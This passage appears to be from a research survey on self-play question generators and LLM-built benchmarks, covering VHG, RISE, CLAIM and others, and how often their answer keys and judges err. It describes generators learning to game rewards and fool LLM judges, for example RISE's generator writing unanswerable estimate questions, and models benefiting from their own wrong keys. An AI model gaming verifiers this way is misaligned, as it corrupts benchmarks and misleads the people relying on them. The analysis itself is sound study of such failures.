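*EvoVid* (2026), which describes a self-play system for questions about videos, reports that the untrained base model's accuracy fell from 33.0% on the first iteration's questions to 13.5% on the third's, measured against GPT-5.4's answers. The paper interprets this drop as a more challenging curriculum. The trained solver did better on the third set, at 22.0%, so at least some of those questions were probably sound. The other 78% could be hard, faulty or a mixture of both.

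### Keys that people checked

One study, *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), used human checkers to audit the answer keys of question generators trained with R-Zero's reward. In each round, a strong model proposed answers to 200 generated questions, and people verified and corrected those answers. Without the paper's improvements, the share of correct majority-vote keys fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. R-Zero's decline is therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of using models as graders. However, the checkers saw the proposed answers first, which may have influenced them, and the published figure covers wrong keys without separating out ill-posed questions.

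Wei and colleagues also tested a filter for evenly split votes, which keeps a question only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A six-to-four split, for example, would not pass. On the fifth round's questions, giving the generator a record of the solver's past mistakes raised key accuracy from 65% to 72%, and training with the filter as well raised it to 75%. But the filter only affects which questions the solver trains on, so the generator is still rewarded most for questions that split the vote evenly.

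Answer keys don't have to become less accurate during training. *D²Evo* (2026) reports that agreement between majority-vote keys and GPT-5.2's answers rose from 70% to 77% over three iterations of an 8-billion-parameter model, while the questions became harder. Its generator writes each question from an existing one instead of from scratch. Starting from a sound question may make it easier to write another sound one, although the systems also differ in other ways.

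### A judge that scores only the answers

Majority voting isn't possible for open-ended tasks, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned judge to score the solver's responses. A task's reward is 1 minus the average score of the responses to it, minus a penalty for repetition. The judge doesn't score the task itself, which is checked only for format.

A low score can therefore mean that the solver is weak, that the task has no good answer, or that the judge underrates good answers to that kind of task. The generator receives the same reward in all three cases. There is a similar ambiguity in training generators for red teaming, as in Beutel and colleagues (2024), because a successful attack may be due to a weak target model or a weak grader.

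Chu and colleagues then train the solver on the tasks with the widest spread of scores. This should remove tasks on which every response scores badly, but by then the generator has already been rewarded for them.

Even so, the solver kept improving for at least ten iterations and outscored earlier self-play systems by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver also improved, from an average of 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks before training to 49.9 after three iterations, even though Gemini agreed with fewer than half of the answer keys by then. Solvers can evidently learn from badly flawed questions. A solver's improvement is therefore weak evidence that the questions are valid, and wrong keys do more harm in a benchmark than in training.

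### VHG with a symbolic checker

VHG, which Lai and colleagues built, checks that an item is valid before rewarding its difficulty. The reward is zero if the item is rejected and otherwise equals the fraction of solver attempts that fail.

The generator and solver both start as Qwen3-4B-Base. The generator first learns the format by imitating a small set of examples from a DeepSeek model. It then trains with GRPO, writing eight drafts for each seed. The verifier screens every draft, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed during this stage, attempts each accepted item ten times. Afterwards, the solver trains on a selection of accepted items from several stages of the generator's training. Lai and colleagues ran this cycle three times for integrals and once for general mathematics.

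For integrals, the generator receives a function and uses it to build a harder problem. Starting from −1/x, for example, it produced

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx.

The antiderivative is −sin(ln|x|)/x, which is the seed multiplied by sin(ln|x|). Finding it takes some insight, but differentiating it is enough to check the answer.

The first training run went as follows. The last column is calculated from VHG's reward rule and the two columns before it.

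| Training step | Valid items | Solver accuracy on valid items | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

Validity improved first, and the questions became harder only later, probably because under the reward rule there was initially more to gain from validity. At the start, making every item valid without changing its difficulty would have raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.64, while making every valid item unsolvable would have raised it only to 0.31. By step 50, the first change would have brought the average to 0.58 and the second to 0.65, so there was more to gain from difficulty. Between steps 50 and 200, the share of all drafts that were both valid and hard (solved in at most three of ten attempts) rose from 27.5% to 58.5%.

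A generator rewarded directly for defeating the solver wrote more valid items as training went on, because invalid items received no reward. R-Zero's answer keys showed the opposite trend.

### What an exact check guarantees

Lai and colleagues claim that a generator can't game the reward with invalid problems, which is close to true for integrals. The checker tests the property that makes the key correct, so being persuasive doesn't help a solution pass. The exact check also lets VHG keep valid problems that the solver never gets right, which made up 8.7% of its candidates by the third iteration. R-Zero can't include these problems because its key has to be an answer that the solver gave.

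The system can still overestimate an item's difficulty, because algebra programs sometimes fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. If the solver writes a correct antiderivative in an unusual form and the checker rejects it, the item is rated as harder and receives a higher reward. Lai and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

A valid item may also be of little use. The average valid expression grew from 24 symbols and operations at the end of the first iteration to 44 at the end of the third. One published challenge, which Qwen3-4B-Base never solved in the sampled attempts, is a long sum of terms containing cube roots, exponentials and logarithms. The sum is the derivative of the product of the seed and log x, expanded with the product rule. The answer key is correct, but much of the difficulty may come from untangling the expression. A sample of 249 valid items from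 the first iteration also contained only 102 different functions to integrate, so a benchmark builder would have to remove duplicates.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies an exact check to programming. One model proposes coding tasks and solves them. A code executor checks that each proposed task's program has valid syntax, is safe and gives the same output every time. If the task is to predict a program's output, running the program produces the answer key. The program is itself the question, so the key always matches it, whereas a program written to compute the answer to a question in English may not match the question. The generator could still propose pointless programs, but the executor will always compute the correct output. However, few subjects allow questions of this form.

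### VHG with an LLM judge

For general mathematics, VHG needs a learned verifier. A fixed program first rejects drafts that are malformed, have no final answer or more than one, nearly copy the seed, or give a degenerate answer such as "no solution". DeepSeek V3.2 then reads the seed and the new item, each with its solution, and reasons briefly. It judges the new question and its solution, and decides whether the item is still related to the seed and more than a trivial copy. The generator can earn a reward only if DeepSeek V3.2 approves the item.

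This judge sees the proposed answer before working out its own, and it isn't required to commit to an answer first. That requirement helped most in Zhou's experiments. The generator's instructions forbid caveats, failed attempts and opening claims to have checked the solution. This should prevent the self-praise that fooled the judge in AdvancedIF, but it also removes signs of doubt that might have alerted this judge to a mistake.

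Lai and colleagues report no human audit of the items that the judge accepted and no estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. In the appendices, they describe using GPT-5.6 to sort a sample of 100 accepted problems by subject, structure and type of change from the seed. It found 99 different structures, but the analysis measured variety, not correctness, and they note that no human annotator validated the labels. They also estimate how many general-mathematics items are valid at each level of difficulty, but they use a soft verifier to decide validity, so the estimate can't reveal errors that the verifier misses.

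According to the appendix on limitations, the LLM judge can accept subtle errors, underspecified problems and the products of reward hacking. The paper claims exact validity only for the symbolic checker, so the claim that hacking is impossible is unsupported for general mathematics. Whether invalid items benefit the generator there depends on the judge's error rates and the solver's accuracy, as the inequality in the theory section shows. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate that the inequality requires.

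VHG also includes a second verifier, GPT-5.4, which checks the candidates that the solver got right in 10% to 90% of attempts before the solver trains on them. GPT-5.4's verdicts are never used to reward the generator, so it serves as a held-out verifier. Lai and colleagues don't report what share of DeepSeek-approved items GPT-5.4 rejected, which would have been useful evidence about the DeepSeek judge, particularly if tracked during training.

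Some of the published examples are simple enough to check by hand. One seed concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c and gives the values of two expressions involving its angles. By the law of tangents, these values fix the ratio of the sides as a : b : c = 13 : 15 : 14, and the answer is

(a − b) / (a + b) = (13 − 15) / (13 + 15) = −1/14.

The generated "challenge" asks for the same quantity as the seed and adds the condition a/13 = b/15. The seed already implied this condition, so the answer is still −1/14. Stating the condition makes the problem easier because it leads straight to the answer. The item is valid, but it is the kind of trivial copy that the judge is instructed to reject.

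Another generated question asks the solver to "fully factor" 12x⁴ − 27. The answer is 3(2x² − 3)(2x² + 3) with whole-number coefficients, but 2x² − 3 factors further if real coefficients are allowed. Most textbook authors would intend the first answer. The seed, 2x² − 8, factors the same way in both cases. A few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show the kind of decision a human auditor would have to make.

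### What the solver gains show

The table gives the percentage of problems each solver got right in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. The first two columns come from AntiderivBench, a set of problems from a university integration contest. Lai and colleagues assembled the Integral Stress Test from textbook and online problems.

| Solver training | Contest finals | Contest qualifier | Integral Stress Test | General mathematics |
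|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| R-Zero, best iteration overall | 30.7 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| VHG | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 |

The gains over the untrained model are large in both settings, but ordinary GRPO also achieves much of the improvement in general mathematics. VHG leads GRPO by 1.4 points there, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9. For integrals, the overall lead was already 4.3 points after one iteration. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, so the 1.4-point lead is less certain than its interval implies.

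The solver also never trains on items where none of its attempts match the key, because they fall outside the 10% to 90% range. But the generator earns its highest reward for these items, and wrong keys are likely to be most common among them. The solver's gains are therefore weak evidence about the items that a builder of a very hard benchmark would most want to keep.

### RISE and its supervisor

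*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a learned verifier's errors while a question generator was training. One copy of a vision-language model writes a question about a picture, and another, the solver, answers it ten times. A supervisor then judges whether the question makes sense, whether the picture alone is enough to answer it, and whether it tests the skill the generator declared. The supervisor is the current solver with a different prompt, so its weights change as the solver learns.

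Let c be the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. A correctly formatted question earns

reward = min(c, 1 − c) + 0.2 × valid + 0.2 × skill bonus,

where valid is the supervisor's verdict, 1 or 0, and the skill bonus favours types of question that have recently been rare. Unlike VHG, RISE adds the validity verdict to the reward instead of multiplying by it. Leaving the skill bonus aside, an invalid question that splits the answers evenly earns 0.5, while a valid one on which eight of ten answers agree earns 0.4. Xu and colleagues say that the generator can't earn a high reward merely by confusing the solver, but with these weights it can. The supervisor is stricter about the solver's training data, where it must approve both the question and the majority-vote key.

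Without the supervisor, the share of items with a valid question and a correct key fell below 10% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to about 30% for the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. Many of the bad questions asked for an estimate, such as a quantity or physical value that nobody could determine from one picture. Xu and colleagues explain that the solver's guesses at such values vary, which brings agreement close to the level that earns the highest reward. The generator learned this exploit on its own, whereas Lyu and colleagues had to seed theirs in an answer generator.

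The bad questions eventually harmed the weaker solver. In a version without the supervisor or the skill bonus, its average benchmark score fell from 50.4 at step 40 to 44.9 at step 60, below the untrained model's 48.2. Adding the supervisor kept the score at 51.7. This collapse happened when the two models switched turns every five steps. With turns of 20 steps, the score without the supervisor was still 50.0 at the end, perhaps because the generator had fewer chances to adapt to the latest solver. Qwen3-VL-8B did not collapse, and finished only 1.2 points lower without the supervisor than with it.

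To measure the supervisor's errors, Xu and colleagues compared its decisions during Qwen3-VL's training with those of a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The supervisor rejected around 90% of the items that Qwen3.5-Plus labeled faulty, which corresponds to an FPR of about 10%. Around 70% of the items it rejected were faulty. Neither figure clearly declined over training.

At these rates, if 500 of 1,000 candidates were faulty, the supervisor would accept 50 of them and about 307 of the 500 good ones, so 14% of the accepted items would be faulty. But the supervisor's FPR stayed stable, which is better than what Wang found with answer generators, where the best judge's FPR tripled.

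Several factors may explain the difference. Approval adds only 0.2 to the reward, so training reinforces deceiving the supervisor less. The supervisor also changes every few steps, which may make its mistakes harder to learn. The measurement seems to cover the supervisor's verdicts on keys as well as questions, but only those on questions affect the generator's reward. Qwen3.5-Plus comes from the same model family and may miss some of the same faults. The result is encouraging for a verifier under mild pressure, but VHG's judge has much more influence over the reward.

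### The missing experiment

None of these studies both trained a question generator against an LLM judge and had people audit the accepted items without knowing the judge's verdict or when the generator wrote each item. Lai and colleagues trained against such a judge but report no human audit. Wei and colleagues had people check the answer keys, but their generator's reward didn't include an LLM judge. Xu and colleagues audited their supervisor with another model.

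A first version of the experiment wouldn't need any people, because VHG's integral task already has an exact checker, SymPy. An experimenter could let an LLM judge decide the reward and keep SymPy's verdicts hidden for the audit. About 69% of the untrained generator's integrals were invalid, so it would have many chances to find mistakes that the judge misses. A second group of generators, with SymPy deciding the reward, would show what happens to the judge's error rates when fooling it isn't rewarded. A third group, rewarded only for the judge's approval, would show how much the difficulty bonus adds. Each group would need several runs, since Zhou found inflated pass rates in only three of five otherwise identical runs with Gemma.

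An experiment on integrals can't test for ambiguity or missing information, so the full experiment would move to general mathematics and use human experts. They would receive questions the model wrote before, during and after training, in random order, mixed with human-written questions and a few deliberately flawed ones to measure the experts' accuracy. Two experts would solve each question independently before seeing its answer key. They would then label the question as valid, wrongly keyed, ambiguous or missing information, and a third expert would settle disagreements.

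The sample has to include rejected items, because accepted ones alone can't give the FPR. If a is the judge's acceptance rate, b the invalid share among accepted items and r the invalid share among rejected ones, then

FPR = a × b / (a × b + (1 − a) × r).

In the earlier example of a judge with a 10% FPR, an auditor who checked only the accepted items would find 2.7% of them invalid and could not tell whether the judge was strict or had received few bad items.

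The audit would be affordable. The experts would need to check about 140 accepted items at each of two training stages to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the invalid share from 5% to 15%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the same probability would take about 435 items per stage. The experimenter should draw these samples before applying any difficulty filter and record the solver's results on each item, so that the same labels can also show which valid and invalid items a filter would have kept.

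If the FPR rose when the judge controlled the reward but stayed level when SymPy did, that would be strong evidence that the generator had learned which invalid items the judge accepts. The invalid share of accepted items might still fall in the same run, because the generator could also be writing fewer invalid items overall.

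## Audits of benchmarks whose items an LLM judge approved

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but several teams have checked the items that finished pipelines produced. None of these teams trained a generator's weights against a judge. The strongest pressure comes from CLAIM, which writes English tests for American schools and feeds an LLM evaluator's verdicts back into its prompts. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM and tests its output. The table orders the four pipelines from mildest to strongest pressure.

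| Pipeline | What shapes the items | Auditor | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchBench | One-off filter | Two people, 146 items | 3.4% |
| BenchMaker | Self-correction, then feedback of the hardest items | The developers, 80 items | 7.5% |
| AutoBencher | Search for difficult topics | Crowd workers | 5% |
| CLAIM | Feedback of the evaluator's verdicts | Three LLM judges, 390 items | Depends on the judge |

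These rates can't be ranked against each other, because the auditors looked for different faults in different kinds of question.

### BenchBench and the problem of rare faults

BenchBench's filter removed 10.7% of the 16,669 generated items. Zheng and colleagues then had two people independently rate 150 items, 25 from each of six question-writing models. Both raters completed 146 items, and five of those (3.4%) were marked as fatally flawed by at least one rater.

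The raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.32. Both figures are right. They imply that the raters disagreed on four items and that both marked only one as flawed. That makes 6 "flawed" verdicts out of 292. If the raters had scattered those 6 verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 95.96% of items, because almost every verdict was "not flawed". Alpha is the share of the remaining gap that they closed:

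alpha = (97.26 − 95.96) / (100 − 95.96) = 0.32.

The raters agreed that most items were fine but not on which ones were bad, which is what an audit is meant to find. The fault rate is 3.4% counting every item that at least one rater objected to, and 0.7% counting only those that both did. The raters also scored the correctness of each answer key from 1 to 5, and their agreement on these scores was about what chance would give (alpha = 0.02). Zheng and colleagues attribute this to raters using the scale differently and giving mostly high scores.

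The audit doesn't give the filter's false positive rate either. It sampled from all generated items, not just those the filter kept, and Zheng and colleagues report results by question writer, not by the filter's verdict.

Item discrimination offers indirect evidence about the items the filter kept. An item discriminates well if the models that get it right also do well on the rest of the benchmark. A wrong answer key lowers discrimination because the strongest models are marked wrong. Across the six question writers, those with more items removed by the filter had lower discrimination among their remaining items (correlation −0.62). This could mean that writers that produce more faulty items also get more of them past the filter. But GPT-5 mini accounts for most of the pattern, and the correlation among the other five writers is about −0.15.

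### BenchMaker's 80 items

BenchMaker, built by Yuan and colleagues, has its generator check its own work at each step and then answer the finished question several times. If the most common answer differs from the key, the generator compares the two solutions and chooses one. The items it most often gets wrong then go into later prompts as examples to surpass. The LLM judge, o3-mini, scores only the result, so it is a held-out verifier.

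The developers checked 80 random items by hand. Three had wrong keys and three had confusing questions. The judge accepted three of these six faulty items and rejected two of the 74 sound ones, for an FPR of 50% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 97%. Because the FPR estimate is based on only six items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The interval for the overall fault rate is roughly 3% to 15%.

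The judge's count of five faulty items was close to the human count of six only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A builder could have used the count to estimate the fault rate fairly well, but removing the items the judge flagged would have left half of the faulty ones in. It is also unclear which judge these numbers describe, because Yuan and colleagues give the same counts for a different judge, Qwen-Plus, in their 2025 preprint. They also say that the three confusing questions had no correct option.

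The published paper also gives the results after the developers added each step to the mathematics pipeline. The middle column is o3-mini's average correctness score, adjusted so that the human-made MATH benchmark scores 1.

| Version | Correctness score | Models' error rate on the hardest items |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction steps | 0.660 | 54.8% |
| With both correction steps | 0.987 | 43.4% |
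| With the hardest items fed back | 0.971 | 60.1% |
| With difficulty strategies as well | 0.922 | 65.0% |

Correcting the keys made the hardest items look easier, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong keys had inflated their difficulty. Pushing for difficulty then made the items harder again but somewhat less correct. This is close to a comparison of one pipeline with and without feedback, but the feedback rewarded difficulty, not the judge's approval, and a model did the auditing. The judge also tends to give lower scores when it writes longer explanations, and the adjustment for this may hide some faults, because a wrong key may itself be a reason for a long explanation.

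### Wrong keys favour the model that wrote them

A benchmark can still rank models correctly when 7.5% of its items are faulty. On language understanding, 21 models' scores on BenchMaker's items correlated at 0.969 with their scores on the human-made MMLU-Pro benchmark. The preprint explains that if a share K of the items is faulty and every model does equally well on those, the faulty items multiply the gap between any two models' scores by 1 − K but don't change which model scores higher.

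That assumption fails for the model that wrote the answer keys. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a benchmark with BenchMaker and then take all seven benchmarks. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. A model's ratio was higher on its own benchmark than on the human-made one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average accuracy is 60%, the mathematics difference is about six percentage points.

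To find the cause, they changed one factor at a time. Keeping human-written mathematics questions but replacing the keys with a model's own answers raised that model's ratio by 0.092, because a model that repeats a mistake from its key when it takes the test gets credit for it. Letting the model reword the questions raised the ratio by only 0.021, and letting it choose the questions raised it by 0.025. In that last test, o3-mini supplied the keys and reworded the questions in place of people. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

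A generator that matches its own wrong answer keys can overtake a more accurate model. Suppose 7.5% of the keys are wrong, and the generator answers 78% of the valid items correctly while a rival answers 80%. If the rival never matches a wrong key, it scores 74.0%. If the generator matches half of them, it scores 75.9%.

It is less clear whether the advantage extends to other models from the same company. On BenchBench's English computer-science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on items written by their own family than on other items, and most other families also had small advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only Claude model in the test, scored 9.1 points lower on the items it had written. Part of that gap arose because its items were somewhat harder than most for the models as a group. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading these gaps as favouritism.

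Combining benchmarks from several generators reduced the self-bias in mathematics from 0.100 to 0.022. Dilution explains most of this reduction, because with five generators a fifth of the items are a model's own, and a fifth of 0.100 is 0.020. Mixing does not correct wrong answer keys that all the generators would have written.

### AutoBencher's search for hard topics

Li and colleagues' AutoBencher takes its answer keys from Wikipedia and Python code and uses no LLM judge to approve its items, but it is a useful comparison because its search strongly favours difficulty. The search runs for eight rounds of five topics each and generates 50 questions on every topic that passes an importance check. The final selection favours topics on which even the best model scores poorly, the models' scores vary widely, and the models rank in an unexpected order.

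Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk found errors in 5% of the items. The rate was 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. Li and colleagues compare this with error rates of 1% to 5% in datasets made by people.

Errors at this rate can't explain most of the difficulty. The best model got 47.5% of the science questions wrong, compared with 14.4% when the generator chose topics without feedback. Even if that model was marked wrong on every faulty item, those items would account for only about 7 of the 47.5 points. The crowd workers would also have to check the items written without the search to show whether the search raised the share of faulty items.

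An answer key can be factually correct and still not answer the question. One published science question asks what happened to ammonoids during the Permian–Triassic extinction, but its key describes a decline 10 million years earlier. Another asks for a carbon isotope ratio "below normal" without making clear what to calculate. Someone who checked only whether the source article supports the key could approve both. Li and colleagues picked their examples at random, but they give too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

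### CLAIM: verdicts that return to the prompt

CLAIM writes items for grades 1 to 12. These are multiple-choice items with one correct option, multiple-choice items with several, and fill-in-the-blank items, for which the key must list every acceptable answer. A commercial LLM evaluator scores each item on more than 100 criteria, and the weakest area limits the total. An item passes if it scores above 0.85.

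The generator drafts an item and then, in the same conversation, criticizes it as a hostile reviewer. Each prompt contains three items the evaluator previously accepted and three it rejected, with its reasons for rejecting them. The prompt also contains ten correction rules for the skill being tested, drawn from a store of 44,844 that the system extracted from past verdicts. The developers added general rules of their own after studying failures, and the set for fill-in-the-blank items grew from about 15 to 42.

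The pass rate rose as the rules accumulated. For Grade 12 fill-in-the-blank items written by the model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 68.6% to 88.5% in a week. In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items, and 97.8% passed.

To check that pass rate, Chen and colleagues then gave 390 items to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, none of which comes from the company that made the generator. The sample contained 100 random items of each kind from the final run, plus 30 of each kind that the evaluator had rejected. The judges didn't know the evaluator's verdicts and used separate instructions, which told them to reject items only for serious faults such as a wrong or incomplete key, an ambiguous question or a mismatch with the grade. The table shows the percentage of the random items that each judge accepted. The last column weights the three kinds by their share of the final run.

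| Judge | One correct option | Several correct options | Fill-in-the-blank | Whole run, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM's evaluator | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 96 | 67 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 95 | 87 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 100 | 99 | nearly 100 |

The judges disagree mainly about fill-in-the-blank items. Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in-the-blank items that the evaluator had passed, compared with 1.0% of single-answer multiple-choice items and none of the other multiple-choice items. Their most common complaint was that the answer key left out acceptable answers, which accounted for 12 of GPT-5.1's 13 rejections and 18 of Gemini's 31. At the 9.9% rate, both judges would reject about 360 of the fill-in-the-blank items that passed in the final run, although this estimate rests on fewer than 100 items.

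### What a kappa of 0.13 means

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. After they adjusted for the rarity of failures in the final run, each outside judge's agreement with the evaluator was about 0.13.

An approximate example with GPT-5.1 shows why the figure is so low. Of 1,000 items from the final run, the evaluator would reject about 22 and GPT-5.1 about 77, but only about 8 items would be rejected by both. The two would agree on 91.7% of the items, compared with 90.4% by chance, which is only 13% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. As in BenchBench, nearly all the agreement is on items that neither rejected.

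The overlap matters more here than in BenchBench because the evaluator's objections become instructions for the generator. GPT-5.1 accepted about two thirds of the items that the evaluator had failed, and Gemini accepted 44%. Many of the 44,844 rules may therefore steer the generator away from features that other capable judges don't consider serious faults. Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' different instructions, since the evaluator also marks items down for lesser problems.

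These results don't show that the evaluator is worse than the other judges. On the full sample of 390 items, before any adjustment for rarity, its kappa was 0.43 with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT-5.1, while Gemini and GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.40 with each other. The 0.13 isn't comparable with these figures because it describes a different mix of items. Outside judges can also share errors, as the earlier results on panels showed, so even an objection from both Gemini and GPT-5.1 could be wrong.

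A high acceptance rate can be weak evidence of item quality. Qwen3-235B accepted 299 of the 300 random items, and it also accepted 92% of those the evaluator had failed. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 of the evaluator's verdicts. The model agreed with the evaluator on 93.4% of new items, but a program that passed everything would have scored 93.3%. Two more rounds of training raised the share of failures it caught from 8% to 63%, but only 15% of the items it then flagged were ones the evaluator had failed.

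### Why missing answers are easy to miss

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a second paper by much the same team, helps explain the complaint about incomplete keys. It compared how well models judge a single candidate answer with how well they list all the correct ones. One task used simple rules, such as which words in a list contain a double letter, so that a program could determine the complete answer. It scored both abilities with F1, which is 1 only if the model includes every correct answer and no wrong ones. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.29.

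The models understood the rule but had trouble producing the list. When they wrote the rule as a short program instead, their F1 was about 0.99. These models answered in one attempt without reasoning first. Reasoning fixed this for GPT-5.1 on the word lists, but it did not reliably fix the harder task of writing test suites for code. Models that judged individual programs fairly well wrote suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models invented requirements that the task never stated. A solver that always wrote correct programs would score in that range on such a benchmark, and the items would look very hard.

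Reviewers also overlook omissions. When the researchers planted errors in answer sets, models detected an added wrong answer six to seven times as often as a missing correct one. A reviewer can see an added answer and question it, but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Any judge that approves answer keys may well have the same weakness. The paper also reports that omissions outnumbered additions ten to one among key errors in school-test items, but those items come from the CLAIM project, so they don't independently confirm CLAIM's results.

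One remedy that worked for code was to discard every test suite that rejected a program already known to be correct. The rate of wrongful rejections fell from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less for most of the models, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. Running a trusted program to correct the expected outputs made between 3 and 11 times as many suites usable. Both methods need a correct solution that does not come from the generator.

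### Did the feedback cause the faults?

Together, the two papers suggest how CLAIM's loop could have made omissions worse. If the evaluator detects extra answers more readily than missing ones, its feedback will push the generator towards shorter answer keys. A small audit by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They examined every Grade 12 fill-in-the-blank item that failed in each round of rule writing, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator. After they added rules against loose answers, failures from extra answers fell from 8 to 3 and failures from missing answers rose from 2 to 4.

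With only 10 to 12 failures a round, that could easily be chance, and the count covers only items that the evaluator caught. A simpler explanation for the omissions is that models are bad at listing answers, with or without feedback. The outside judges saw only items written with the feedback loop running, so their results can't show whether the loop contributed to the omissions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from exploiting the evaluator's quirks.

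When the evaluator scored 2,778 items again to test its consistency, its verdict changed for 6.2% of items with one correct option and 6.6% of fill-in-the-blank items, so noisier judging doesn't explain the difference between those two kinds. But repeated scoring can't reveal faults that the judge consistently misses.

There are also no results from students. Their answers would show which acceptable responses the keys leave out and whether the items labelled hard are hard. Without them, the nearly equal pass rates of easy and hard items (97.9% and 97.4%) show only that the evaluator rated both kinds as suitable for their labels.

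The audits in this section don't compare the same pipeline before and after the feedback loop. A single audit at the end isn't enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator always accepts 90% of valid items, and feedback raises its overall pass rate from 69% to 88.5%, about the rise seen with Kimi. At least three different histories could produce those figures.

| Stage, per 1,000 drafts | Valid drafts | FPR | Invalid share of accepted items |
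|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 700 | 20% | 9% |
| After, if the items simply improved | 979 | 20% | 0.5% |
| After, if they improved and also exploited the evaluator | 898 | 75% | 9% |
| After, if they only exploited the evaluator | 700 | 85% | 29% |

In the third row, audits of the accepted items would find 9% invalid both before and after feedback. Both audits would therefore need to include rejected drafts, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

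CLAIM's developers could make this comparison with software they have already built, which can switch off the correction rules, the rejected examples and the hostile review one at a time. They have also planned a blind human check of 360 items, but the paper reports no results from switching off these components or from the human check. They could have the same generator write items for the same skills with the feedback on and off, mix the two sets, and have people rate a large enough sample. Comparing Kimi's items from the start and end of that week would be an easy first test, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because Kimi wrote some of its items with the hostile review and most without it.

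## Measurements of what difficulty filters keep

The human audits above found faults in 3% to 8% of items. A benchmark made only of the hardest items can have a far higher fault rate, because models fail an item with a wrong answer key however easy the question is. Measuring this requires many items with known true answers and many models to use as filters. Guo had both with ImageNet, a set of photographs each labeled with one of 1,000 classes.

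### Wrong labels among the hardest images

Two groups have independently relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For ReImageNet, annotators boxed and named every noticeable object in each image. Guo counted an original label as wrong if its class was not among those objects, which was true of 11.1% of images. For ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had suggested, and 15.7% of the original labels came out wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

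Guo used 103 public image classifiers as difficulty filters. A filter keeps an image if the chosen classifiers fail to give its original label. The table covers the 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, with ReImageNet as the ground truth.

| Filter | Share of images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard network (ResNet-50) fails | 24% | 28% |
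| At least 50 of the 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% |

By Guo's counts, the strictest filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Of the images it kept, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were what a benchmark builder wants, with one labelled object, a correct label and no classifier able to name the object.

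Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label, a common way to look for label errors, and took the same number from the bottom of the list. Of those, 58% had wrong labels, so the difficulty filter was about as good at finding errors as a method meant for that purpose. But a benchmark builder publishes the images the filter selects, including the mislabeled ones that someone looking for errors would correct or discard.

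### A curve for the share of errors

How a builder tightens the filter matters less than how few images get through. If f is the fraction of images that survive, most of Guo's filters fall close to

wrong share after = 1.3 × wrong share before × f^(−0.47).

Each time the number of items a filter keeps halves, the share of them with wrong labels rises about 1.4-fold. The factor is 1.34 when the builder makes the filter stricter by adding models, and 1.49 when the builder requires one model to fail on more crops of the same image. Across 462 filters, the formula is off by 1.4 percentage points on average, but for the strictest filter it predicts 67% wrong labels, compared with a measured 61%.

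Guo tested the curve on two families of classifier that were not used to fit it, and fixed the predictions before looking at the results. The first family had 22 models trained to match images with text, and the second had 14 models pretrained on much larger collections. The predictions, which adjust the curve slightly for the type of filter, were off by an average of 2.4 points in each family. This shows that the curve holds for new models on the same photographs.

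Guo then replayed the filtering rules of three published benchmarks on ImageNet's validation images, and also tried a new set of photographs, ImageNet-V2.

| Filter | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on all 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on all ten crops | 60.4% | 24.1% |
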